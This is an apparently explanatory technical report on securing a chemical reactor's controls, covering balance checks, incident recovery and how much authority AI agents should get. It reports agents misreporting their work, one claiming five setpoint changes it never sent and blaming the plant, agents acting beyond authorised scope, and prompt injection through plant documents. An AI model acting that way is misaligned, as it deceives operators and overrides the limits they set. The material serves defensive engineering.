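Operators who suspect a false reading can compare it with a second sensor. The reactor already has one level sensor for control and another for the safety function, so an alarm can sound when they differ by more than a few points. The comparison should run outside the control system, on a separate computer or a panel meter wired to both sensors, because an intruder in the PLC could otherwise falsify the result. The comparison also fails if one configuration computer can reconfigure both sensors.

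A mass balance uses different instruments. Whatever flows into the reactor and doesn't flow out must still be inside, so the level L after a time t should be

L = L₀ + 100 × (F_in − F_out) × t / M,

where L₀ is the starting level in percent, F_in and F_out are the flows in kilograms a second, and M is the mass that fills the vessel.

Suppose the vessel holds 2,000 kilograms when full, so each percentage point is 20 kilograms. The display shows a constant 60%. The feed meter reads 0.30 kilograms a second and the product meter reads 0.20, so the reactor is gaining 0.10 kilograms a second, or 360 kilograms an hour, and the level should be rising by 18 points an hour. If the flow readings are right, the true level will reach the new trip limit of 80% after 67 minutes and the top of the vessel after 2 hours 13 minutes.

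No instrument is exact, so the alarm needs a threshold. If each flow meter may be wrong by 1%, the errors could add up to 0.005 kilograms a second, or 0.9 points in an hour. If the level reading also wanders by up to a point, measurement error alone could produce a gap of 1.9 points in an hour. Setting the threshold at two points and restarting the calculation every hour avoids most false alarms. In the example, the gap reaches two points after about seven minutes, an hour before the trip.

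This check would miss a slow rise. At 1.8 points an hour, the true level would reach 80% in about 11 hours without setting off the alarm. But a technician who read the sight glass at the end of an eight-hour shift would find the level 14 points above the display. Used together, the two methods can catch both fast and slow changes.

The balance can show that the readings are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. A faulty flow meter or a leak would also produce a gap, and a change in the liquid's density would alter the level without changing the mass. An attacker who understands the process and can change all three readings could also make them agree. At least one reading should therefore come from an instrument that is not connected to the control system, such as a scale under the feed tank with its own dial.

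An energy balance does the same for temperature. At the orifice's limit of 0.3 kilograms a second, the reaction releases 120 kilowatts. If 3 kilograms of cooling water flow through the jacket every second, and each kilogram takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the water should leave 120/(3 × 4.2) = 9.5°C warmer than it entered. This ignores the heat that the feed and product carry.

If the water warms by only 5°C, it is removing 63 kilowatts, and the other 57 are unaccounted for. The mixture may be heating up while the display shows a false temperature, reactant may be building up without reacting, or one of the readings may be wrong. The first two can lead to a runaway reaction, so operators should stop the feed before investigating the cause.

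CISA divides methods of detecting abnormal behaviour in a control network into those that learn normal operation from past data and those that define valid behaviour in advance. Mass and energy balances belong to the second group. They need no training data, but someone who knows the process has to write them. They also apply during start-up, provided the calculation includes the heat that warms the equipment.

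Local gauges are the last resort when every electronic reading is in doubt. Sight glasses, dial thermometers and spring pressure gauges have no data connection, but deposits can block them and dirt can make them unreadable. Operators should read them on every round and record the values alongside the displayed ones, because a gauge that nobody has checked for a year is unlikely to be much use during an attack.

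### After an unexplained trip

Most trips without an obvious cause come from a faulty part, but the plant should treat each one as a possible intrusion until somebody has identified the part. Staff first accepted an ordinary explanation at Petro Rabigh in June 2017 and in Poland in December 2025. In a short check, staff can look at the key switch, the active bypasses and the workstation's login records, and compare the running logic with the approved copy on the separate computer.

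Before any of that, operators use the local gauges to confirm that the reactor is in its safe state, with the feed closed, coolant flowing and the temperature falling. If the intrusion is discovered while the process is still running, they have to decide whether to shut the process down. In CISA's examples, shutting down early can limit the harm to financial loss when an intruder has reached the safety network, but the owner may reasonably keep the process running when the compromise is on an engineering workstation that is already disconnected.

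Cutting network connections needs similar care. Disconnecting the business network should not affect the reactor, but disconnecting the PLC from the displays leaves operators unable to see the process, so technicians must be in place to read the gauges first. CISA recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to disconnect which systems, and when.

Investigators want the equipment left alone because restarting it can destroy evidence, but managers want it running again. At Petro Rabigh, cutting the power to the processors cleared their memory, and the reset in Poland erased the controllers' logs. Technicians can ease this conflict by installing a spare controller and moving the suspect one to a bench for the investigators, keeping it powered throughout if its design allows. They should also copy the logs from workstations and network switches, photograph the displays and gauges, and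 write down what each person saw before people confuse their own memories with others' accounts.

A plant that can't stay shut down may have to run by hand for a while. Technicians would stand at the reactor's gauges and hand valves and keep in touch by radio. They could control the level this way because, even with the outlet shut and the feed at its limit of 0.3 kilograms a second, it takes 22 minutes to rise from 60% to 80%. A runaway reaction may leave much less time, so technicians shouldn't run this reactor by hand if they doubt its temperature protection.

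Many plants do not know whether they could run safely in manual mode for long. In a 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 15% said their critical processes could do so for more than 48 hours, and 34% said they partly could. Another 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). All the security chiefs who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, and the sample of chiefs was smaller, so the gap between them is only suggestive. More worryingly, the chiefs said that IT security staff had to take part in 83% of exercises, while the plant managers, engineers and operators who would operate the equipment by hand had to take part in only 58%.

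Rebuilding should start with the engineering workstation, because a compromised one would infect whatever it restored. Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) follow this order in a scenario of an unauthorised command in *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide for manufacturers. They reinstall the engineering software, fetch the stored PLC program, and restore it with a password added. Reinstalling the software requires a licensed copy on site. CISA recommends keeping one for all critical equipment.

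The stored program may itself be harmful, so the FBI advisory tells plants to check backups for malicious logic before using them. Plants can choose a backup from before the intrusion only if investigators know when it began, and estimates for Petro Rabigh ranged from 2014 to May 2017. Engineers may therefore have to check the logic against paper records, such as a cause-and-effect matrix, which lists the valves that must close when each reading crosses its limit. They also have to check the settings of the sensors and valves.

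Before restart, technicians prove each safety function by applying a real or equivalent signal at the sensor and watching the valve move. They check every controller, including those that showed no signs of tampering, because the intruder may have changed those more carefully. They also lift the float switch, check that the raised coolant tank is full, and remove every bypass.

All this takes time, and plants will be under strong pressure to skip some of it. In the SANS survey, 27% of respondents thought they could bring their most critical facility back within a day. Among those who tested their plans at least once a year and fully included industrial equipment in their recovery planning, 46% thought so. These are the respondents' own estimates, and a plant that hurries through the safety tests could restart within a day with the intruder's logic still in place.

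## Deciding what an AI agent may command

A plant's owner may give an AI agent a permission that the plant's other defences are meant to keep from outsiders. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a connection that writes setpoints to a controller. Owners want agents because they can monitor hundreds of readings at once and respond at night. How much authority an agent should have depends on the worst it could do with that authority, which may be very different from what it normally does.

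### Agents and intruders

A command to raise the stirred reactor's temperature setpoint by ten degrees reaches the PLC as the same message whether it comes from an operator, an intruder with a stolen password or an agent that has misread a trend. The account is valid and the number is well formed, so security software that looks for unknown computers or strange messages won't react. The row in the hazard study for all of a controller's outputs being in their most harmful positions therefore also covers an agent with write access.

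An intruder and an AI agent differ in intent, among other things. An intruder who wants to wreck the reactor will search for a combination of commands that does it. An agent usually has an ordinary goal, such as using less steam, so its mistakes aren't aimed at the plant's weakest point. They aren't evenly spread either, because the cheapest way to run a process is often close to one of its limits, and an agent that tries to save money will tend to push in that direction.

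An agent can also be persistent without being hostile. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), language-model agents changed setpoints on a shared installation through a program that limited the changes. One agent used up its total allowance and kept requesting changes until five refusals in a row ended the run. It apparently repeated a request that could not succeed, whereas an intruder would have looked for another way in. But OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests, so a plant should not assume that an agent will always stay within its permissions.

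The most useful difference for design is that the owner can limit an agent. The owner decides which account it uses, which values it can write and how fast it can change them, and can switch it off. These limits work only if they are set in equipment the agent can't alter. An agent might not follow an instruction to keep the level below 70%, but it can't raise the setpoint above 70% if the controller rejects such values.

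An intruder can misuse an agent by injecting instructions into the text it reads. A language model receives its orders and its data as the same kind of text and can mistake one for the other. If the agent reads maintenance notes, alarm descriptions or suppliers' manuals, somebody who can edit those may be able to insert an order, which the agent would carry out with the owner's permissions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) calls this a credible threat as soon as a model reads plant text. Limits outside the agent would still hold. Engineers should therefore decide how much authority to give an agent by considering what a knowledgeable intruder could do with it.

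### Five levels of authority

The table sets out what an agent might do at the reactor, from reading data to changing the safety system.

| Authority | Benefit | Worst command | Safeguard needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Early signs of wear or drift | None over a one-way link, otherwise anything the link accepts | One-way link out of the control network |
| Advising | Faster diagnosis, fewer avoidable shutdowns | Convincing bad advice that an operator follows | Readings and alarms that don't depend on the agent |
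| Changing setpoints within limits | Lower energy use, steadier operation | The worst permitted combination or sequence, at the worst moment | Limits enforced outside the agent, and protection that copes with everything inside them |
| Changing control logic | Much less engineering work | Any output in any position, with the alarms removed | Full change procedure, locked controller, non-programmable safeguards for every serious hazard |
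| Touching safety functions | Little that reading the data wouldn't also provide | Removing a trip, then causing a demand | No safeguard is enough, so no access |

Even read-only access carries some risk. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, recommends that the plant send data out of the control network rather than give the AI system a standing connection into it. An agent that monitors pump vibration also does not need network diagrams, logic diagrams or equipment lists, which the document warns have lasting value to attackers.

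An AI agent's advice can do harm if it fails to mention a fault. In a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, agents monitored a simulated timber kiln, diagnosed faults and requested actions within set limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, and none of the models detected the problem, according to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off. One fault in one simulation isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but an operator who relied on those agents would have had no reason to check the kiln. A second sensor, or weighing the timber, would probably have revealed the drift without any AI.

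Limiting each setpoint to a permitted range may not prevent harm, because the order of changes also matters. Suppose the agent may choose any value within the ranges for the reactor's temperature and feed. It could start a runaway reaction by feeding a cool mixture and warming it later, even though each value is acceptable alone. With four setpoints, engineers could check all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of highest and lowest values and still miss a problem that depends on the order. They have to narrow the ranges until the reactor's orifice, coolant stop and analogue temperature switch can handle anything the agent does within those ranges.

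Narrower ranges don't help with commands such as "open" and "close", which were used in the Aurora test. An agent should issue these only where an interlock it can't change blocks them when the equipment is in the wrong state.

Letting an AI agent write control logic has large benefits but could also do great harm. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built an assistant that writes programs for a PLC, and demonstrated it on a machine that sorts metal discs by colour. Its permissions rise from answering questions to writing code, compiling it and loading it into the controller. The engineer has to start the compilation and confirm the loading. A program that compiles can still push the wrong disc off the belt. The researchers had to explain the machine's layout to the model, because the list of signals didn't show where anything was.

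Kersting and Benndorf also report results for Spec2Control, a system that writes logic for ABB controllers. It got 98.6% of connections right and reduced engineering effort by 94% to 96%. At that accuracy, a program with 200 connections would contain about three wrong ones. Somebody has to find them, but the tool removes some of the work through which engineers used to get to know the program. An agent's logic should therefore go through the same review, comparison and physical tests as a person's, and a person should turn the key that allows it to be loaded onto the controller.

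No agent should be able to write to the safety system. An agent might usefully request a trip over a wire that can't be used to prevent one, but only where a false trip is harmless. It can also draft a bypass request for people to review, since the draft is only advice.

### What plants use and what researchers have simulated

The clearest case of AI agents running a real hazardous process is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several agents there directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas, according to Yokogawa (2025), which supplied them. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, rather than a language model. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's production control system so that the existing safety functions would still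 apply.

Early results included a 10% to 15% reduction in the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less electricity use. These figures come from the supplier, which published them while a detailed evaluation was still under way. A safety engineer would first want to know how often the process approached a trip before and after the agents were introduced, which the figures don't cover.

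Language models mostly have less authority. Timo Lindfors of the IT supplier Advania says in etn.fi's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* that he knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the plant network without human approval. He is talking about network equipment in one country, not control of the process, but suppliers' announcements elsewhere are similarly cautious. Sight Machine (2026) sells software to manufacturers, and its agents start by making recommendations. Customers can later let them control specific settings. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions". The existing deployment the companies plan to build on only monitors the health of control systems, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI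 Agents*.

The agents in *Narrow and Deep* worked on real equipment and brought the controlled value into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The other two runs started with the chamber too warm from other people's experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither run shows whether the target was reachable.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), an earlier experiment, tested planning and control separately. In the planning task, models had to find a valid route from a fault back to normal operation in 180 randomly generated diagrams of operating states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now superseded, always found one within five corrections from a checking program. In the control task, a model adjusted two small laboratory heaters about as well as a conventional controller, though its errors included ignoring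 instructions and using crude approximations of the physics. Two laboratory heaters are far simpler than a reactor, and a conventional controller can already run them at almost no cost.

Fault handling is a better reason to use a language model, because it involves procedures, drawings and alarms that nobody has turned into equations. *OperAItor* (2026) tests this use on a simulated chemical plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Without an agent, 18 of its 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant, at an assumed total cost of $399,000. An agent that prevented some of those stops would save money and avoid some risky restarts.

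In four scenarios where a condenser lost its cooling, however, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could have saved the run. An agent that keeps trying in such a case wastes time, and it makes matters worse if it can delay a trip. *From Detection to Action* (2026) concludes that language models can't yet handle faults well enough to be deployed in a safety-critical plant. It warns that a plausible action can be unsafe simply because it comes too late.

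### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, published CISA's guidance on 3 December 2025. Their strongest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone, and that a model can invent a plausible but false reading or answer.

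The guidance is less strict outside safety decisions. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but it is voluntary and doesn't prohibit such control. The agents at Fadhili could be consistent with it if the plant's conventional safety functions are independent of them. In practice, safety decisions are hard to separate from other control decisions. An agent that raises the level setpoint from 60% to 75% uses up most of the margin below an 80% trip without touching the safety system.

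The guidance also says that any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners should set the performance and safety thresholds at which this happens. For the reactor, conventional automation is the PLC's own level and temperature loops, which keep working when the agent stops. But they would still control to the agent's last setpoints, which may be the reason for stopping it. The plant therefore needs a stored set of approved setpoints and a controlled way to return to them, because a sudden jump could upset the process. Every run in *Narrow and Deep* ended with the original settings restored and read back from the equipment.

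Something other than the agent has to start the return. A timer in the PLC could start it if the agent misses two updates, or an operator could start it by pressing a button wired to the controller.

In spring 2026, CISA, the Australian centre and several of the same partners released broader guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026) warns that agents may gain more permissions than intended or behave unexpectedly, and that accountability may be unclear. The earlier document is more useful to a plant engineer because it deals with physical equipment.

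### How much human approval is worth

Human approval can mean that an operator must accept each command before it reaches the controller, or only that the operator watches the agent and steps in when something goes wrong. Watching works only if the process is slow enough for the operator to step in. An attentive operator could act in the 22 minutes or more that the reactor's level takes to reach the trip, but not within one of the Aurora shocks. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

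Approval in advance avoids that race but slows the agent down, and it depends on the operator's attention. An agent that proposes a change every five minutes requires 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the operator sees one about every ten shifts, after hundreds that were fine. By then, most people would be pressing "accept" without much thought. One concern in the guidance is that operators who rely too heavily on AI will miss safety information whenever the AI misses it.

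The account an agent gives an operator when seeking approval may also be false. In *Narrow and Deep*, 24% to 68% of one model's factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence it had at the time. For a second model, which read the plant's data at every step, the share was 4% to 19%. In one run, an agent reported five setpoint changes during a period of more than three hours in which it sent no commands. For four of the changes, it gave values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the setpoint hadn't moved, and blamed the plant both times. An approval screen should therefore show the present value, the proposed value and live readings taken directly from the controller, with the agent's explanation below them.

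If the operator who approves the agent's commands also responds to the high-level alarm, the two safeguards aren't independent. An operator who approved a higher level an hour ago may well take the alarm for a harmless result of that decision. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) should therefore give credit for at most one of these safeguards, and often for neither.

Yokogawa lists a significant decrease in manual intervention among the benefits at Fadhili, but operators need that practice to stay able to run the unit. CISA warns that they may lose the skills they need when the AI fails, and without those skills the plant can't rely on manual control as a fallback. It recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. A plant could also run without the agent for one shift a week, which would give up some of the savings but test both the fallback and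 the operators.

Despite these objections, human approval suits decisions that are rare, have large consequences and allow time for thought, such as changing the operating mode or control logic. Lindfors says that in many critical environments a second expert already checks a colleague's changes, and that AI should face the same check and present a plan for undoing each change beforehand. For routine setpoints, narrow limits enforced by a machine are better than requiring a person to give approval 96 times a shift. A command check, a deterministic program between the agent and the controller, can apply those limits.

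### What an agent does to the number of demands

An agent with no access to the safety system can still endanger the reactor by making that system act more often. Without an agent, the overfill function has 0.1 demands a year and a PFD of 0.005, which gives 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 overfills a year if there is no other layer of protection. If the agent pushes the level up to the trip point about once a month, there are 12 demands a year, and the same calculation gives 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 overfills a year, or about one every 17 years.

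That answer is too high, because the multiplication only works when demands are rare compared with proof tests. With monthly demands, a hidden failure usually causes an overfill at the next demand, before the yearly test can reveal it. Technicians then repair the function, so each hidden failure can cause at most one overfill. Since the function has only 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year, the reactor can't overfill more often than about 0.01 times a year.

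Let λ be that failure rate, d the number of demands a year, and τ the years between proof tests. If demands arrive at random, the yearly number of overfills is approximately

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dτ)) / (dτ)].

The part in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives after the hidden failure but before the next test.

| Demands a year | Simple product | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
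| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00048 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.0092 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

Even the cap of 0.01 a year is 20 times the original 0.0005, or one overfill a century instead of one in 2,000 years. The formula also assumes that the plant repairs the function after each overfill and keeps operating, which is optimistic for a fatal accident.

More frequent testing no longer helps much. With 12 demands a year, testing every six months lowers the accident rate only from 0.0092 to 0.0083 instead of halving it. The function's rating also changes, because functions with frequent demands are rated on an hourly scale. A total of 0.01 dangerous failures a year is about 1.1 per million hours, and SIL 2 requires fewer than one, so the same sensor, logic solver and valve drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

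This is hard to avoid because an agent sends so many commands. An agent that changes a setpoint every five minutes sends 105,120 commands a year, so it causes 12 demands a year if just one command in 8,760 goes wrong. An extra 0.1 demands a year would double the original rate, and to stay within that limit the agent could make only one such mistake in about a million commands.

An agent might also prevent demands, as *OperAItor*'s designers hope. If it caught half of the reactor's ordinary faults in time, it would remove 0.05 demands a year. Causing one extra demand every 20 years would cancel that gain. A unit that trips every few months has much more to gain from an agent than one that trips once a decade, though improving the control loop might bring the same benefit.

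All these figures hold only if the agent can't affect the safety function. If it could also bypass the function or raise the trip limit, the hardware's failure rate would no longer cap the risk.

### Why an agent has no PFD

Engineers put a shutoff valve's probability of failure into the LOPA, but an AI agent's is harder to estimate. A hundred copies of one language model don't provide the kind of evidence that a hundred valves do, because the copies share the same weaknesses and may all fail in the same unusual situation. Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's answers, so the same readings can produce different commands. Reducing the randomness makes mistakes more repeatable but not necessarily less common.

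An AI agent also fails for different reasons than a valve. Its next command depends on what it has just read, some of which an attacker may have written, whereas a valve rusts regardless of any text. A proof test followed by repair can return a valve to nearly new condition, but no test does this for a model. Vyas and colleagues point out that providers can also change cloud models without notice. They recommend locking the model to an exact version, recording that version, and replaying a set of recorded faults after every update.

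Testing can't easily make up for this. To show with 95% confidence that something fails in no more than one demand in 100, engineers need about 300 demands in a row without a failure. At 0.1 demands a year, one reactor would take 3,000 years to produce them. A simulator can produce them in a day, but simulated demands count only if they resemble the emergencies the plant will face, and engineers must start the count again with each new model version. The common plan of widening an agent's authority as it proves reliable has the same problem, because a good year is evidence about ordinary days, when the agent was unlikely to do much harm anyway.

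A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) should treat the agent as a cause of accidents, never as a protection layer. Engineers can assume that the agent will at some point send the worst command its permissions allow, and check which layers would still prevent the accident. The demands it places on the safety system are easier to deal with because the plant can count them. If the LOPA allows for one demand in ten years and the agent causes two in its first six months, operators should return the reactor to conventional control before investigating why.

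## Checking an agent's commands before they reach the controller

A plant can stop many of an agent's harmful commands by passing all of the agent's commands through a command check, which either writes the proposed value to the controller or rejects it. The check should run on a different computer from the agent and be the agent's only route to the controller. An agent with a second route could bypass the check by accident or on an intruder's instructions.

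### One command from proposal to controller

Suppose the agent wants to raise the stirred reactor's level setpoint from 60% to 66%, so that the reactant stays in the vessel longer and more of it turns into product. Liquid flows in and out at 0.20 kilograms a second. With limits chosen for illustration, the check handles the command as follows:

1. It reads the command in a fixed format that names the setpoint, its present value and the proposed value. It ignores any explanation. If the agent gives the present value as 55%, the check blocks the command, because the agent is working from an outdated picture.
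2. It confirms from a digital signature that the agent sent the command, and looks up what the agent may change. This agent may change the level and temperature setpoints, but not trip limits, operating modes or logic.
3. It compares the value and the rate of change with fixed limits. The setpoint must stay between 50% and 70% and may move by at most 6 points in an hour, so 66% is just acceptable.
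4. It reads the reactor's current state from the instruments and makes sure that the readings are recent and the two level sensors agree within two points. It then evaluates the interlocks. The stirrer must be running, and nobody may have bypassed the overfill function.
5. It simulates the next 30 minutes. The level loop will open the feed valve until the orifice limits the flow to 0.30 kilograms a second. With 0.20 leaving, the level rises 18 points an hour and reaches 66% in 20 minutes. Meanwhile, the reaction releases 0.30 × 400 = 120 kilowatts. The jacket can remove 130, so the temperature holds.
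6. It looks at the interlocks again in case something changed during the simulation, writes 66% to the PLC and reads the value back.

Suppose deposits have cut the heat the jacket can remove to 105 kilowatts. Operators see nothing unusual, since the reaction releases only 80 kilowatts at the normal feed rate. But while the vessel fills, the reaction would release 15 kilowatts more than the jacket can remove, which adds up to 18,000 kilojoules in 20 minutes. If each kilogram takes 3 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the roughly 1,260 kilograms in the vessel would heat up by 18,000/(1,260 × 3) = 4.8°C. A check that allows a rise of 3°C blocks the command, even though the level would not come near a limit.

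The agent could instead propose spreading the same change over an hour. The vessel would then gain 120 kilograms in 3,600 seconds, so the feed would rise only to 0.233 kilograms a second. That feed would release 93 kilowatts, which the dirty jacket can remove.

In outline, the program is short:

```
for each command:
    if the format is wrong:                                 block
    if the agent may not change this setpoint:              block
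    if the value or its rate of change exceeds a limit:     block
    state = current readings
    if the readings are old or disagree:                    fall back
    if an interlock forbids the command in this state:      block
    if simulate(state, present setpoints) breaks a limit:   fall back
    if simulate(state, proposed setpoints) breaks a limit:  block
    if the state has changed since the readings:            start again
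    write the value and read it back
```

Blocking a command leaves the present setpoints in force, which is the right response only if they are safe, so the check also simulates them. If they would break a limit, or the check can't determine the reactor's state, it takes control away from the agent and starts a return to approved settings. The check should run both tests every minute or so, even when the agent sends no commands, and should treat a simulation that crashes or takes too long as a broken limit.

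### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had the same problem long before language models, because many high-performance controllers are too complicated to prove safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version of what became the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

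Simplex combines a complex controller that isn't fully verified, a simple one that is, and a decision module that switches between them. At the reactor, the agent is the complex controller, the PLC's own loops with approved setpoints are the simple one, and the command check is the decision module. Engineers have used Simplex for remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012).

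The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still in a state that controller can recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can take over from there and keep the system within the limits indefinitely. A vessel at 79.9% with the feed valve wide open is below its 80% trip but can't avoid reaching it, so its state is admissible but not recoverable.

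The usual margin is the fastest possible change multiplied by the time between checks. With the outlet shut and the feed at 0.30 kilograms a second, the reactor's level rises 0.9 points a minute. If the simple controller needs up to a minute to close the feed valve, it can still prevent a trip when it starts at a level of about 79%. A check that runs every five minutes has to take over at 74.5%, because the level could rise another 4.5 points before the next check.

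This design lets engineers focus on verifying two small programs, the simple controller and the decision module, instead of a huge one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against a crash of the operating system that all three share. *S3A* describes a version that moves the two trusted programs to separate hardware. It also extends Simplex to cover malware in the complex controller by monitoring the computer's behaviour as well as the physical process.

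A plant with an AI agent will rarely have the full guarantee, because engineers would have to calculate the recoverable states for the whole process. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well they do this. It also describes variants that test proposed command sequences while the system is running and use a stored safe profile if the test takes too long. The reactor's check is closer to these variants, and its reliability depends on how accurate its simulation is.

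### Why the text of a command can't settle its safety

Having a second language model read each command and reject the dangerous ones can't work for many industrial commands, although it would be much easier. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), a study from Singapore Management University, explains why.

Their example is a machine behind a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects when somebody reaches in. An operator asks to set the machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The command is safe when the beams are clear and dangerous when an arm is in the way, but its text is the same in both cases.

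Suppose the correct answer for command c, allow or deny, differs between machine states s₁ and s₂. A filter that calculates its answer from the command's text alone gives the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help. If the filter allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the state where "allow" is correct and 1 − q in the other, so on average it gets q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two right.

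The argument applies to models of any size. Taukoor and colleagues present it as an established mathematical limit on what anyone can decide without the relevant information. In practice, it means that a better model or a longer safety prompt can't make up for a missing sensor reading.

One experiment tested four small models that anyone can download on 15 pairs of cases. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. In 12 pairs, the states differed in a single value, such as whether a pump door was locked.

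| Model | Command only | With the rules | With the rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The three successes without machine state were luck, since the model received identical text for both cases in each pair and its answers varied when it was asked again. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and got 33 of 50 cases right, while the smaller Mistral 7B allowed everything and got 17 right. Mistral Small scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

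Two ready-made content filters were no better as substitutes for a check. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose danger depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless.

A conventional program that applied the rules to the machine state got all 15 pairs right. The same rules had defined the right answers, so the program would have scored 15 even if a rule had been wrong for the real machine. The result shows that the rules and the state together contained enough information to decide, and Taukoor and colleagues claim no more than that.

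The scores with machine state are weak evidence about larger models, which might well get all 15 pairs right. The test is also small, and only the filling station's rules came from a real controller. But once engineers have written the rules and connected the readings, a conventional program can apply the rules exactly, so there is little reason to let a model make the final decision.

None of the commands ran on equipment, and the state was always complete and current. On a real machine, somebody might reach through the light curtain just after the check passes the command, so the machine still needs its own interlock to stop it when someone breaks the beams.

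### A check on a simulated distillation column

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a check with a forward simulation on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates two liquids by their boiling points. The top product had to be 99% pure, and the bottom product could contain at most 1% of the lighter liquid. The study is a single-author preprint and covers one simulated column.

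It compares four configurations. The first has conventional control loops with fixed setpoints. The second uses model predictive control, which calculates the best adjustments from a simplified model of the column. In the third, an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives the predictive controller new purity targets every five minutes. The fourth is the same as the third, except that the agent's commands are checked before they reach the controller.

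Without the check, the agent did better than predictive control alone at bringing the column to its target from an unusual starting point. Its 95th-percentile error was about 35% as large. The agent did far worse at holding the target when the feed changed, with about ten times the error of predictive control. A second language model had about twice the error of predictive control at this task.

The agent's good result from unusual starting points may be overstated, because about half of its runs there didn't finish. Predictive control was also at a disadvantage from those starting points, because its simplified model was accurate only near normal conditions, and Rosenthal didn't test a more advanced version. The bad result is more useful to a plant, since most control loops spend their time holding a steady target. Rosenthal recommends keeping predictive control for that and using a checked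 agent only when the plant needs a new plan.

The check copied the column's state and simulated 30 minutes of operation with the agent's proposed targets. It tested the result against nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the result violated any constraint, the check blocked the proposal and used the last targets it had accepted.

In the main test, the check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the target lay exactly on a safety limit. The column was supposed to produce 99% purity at the top, and the check treated anything above 99% as a violation. After a disturbance, the predictive controller settled 0.004 to 0.06 percentage points too high, so the check predicted a violation even when the agent had proposed the correct target.

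Rosenthal divides the 590 blocks by what happened next:

- In 318 cases, the check replaced a target that differed from the specification with the specification itself.
- In 221 cases, it blocked the specification and replaced it with the same specification, which changed nothing.
- In 51 cases, it blocked the very first proposal, had no earlier target to use, and ended the run.

Fifty of the 51 failed runs were at one operating point, where the agent alone had behaved well. The check made that point unusable.

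Rosenthal says the 318 replacements stopped harmful proposals, and they did keep the column closer to its target. But only 56 of all the blocks had a cause other than the badly placed purity limit, so that limit caused at least 262 of the 318 replacements. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, the check refused 11 of every 12 proposals, good or bad, and improved control mainly by keeping the agent from acting.

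In a plant, the gap between a target and the limits in the check has to be larger than the normal fluctuation of the control loop. The reactor's highest permitted setpoint is 70% and its trip is at 80%, so a limit of 75% in the simulation would tolerate an overshoot of five percentage points.

### Evidence, authority and known faults

A command can be wrong even if it stays within every limit. An agent might correctly recognise that a reactor is losing cooling, but base its response on a flow meter that operators already distrust. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate an agent's recommended action separately from its diagnosis.

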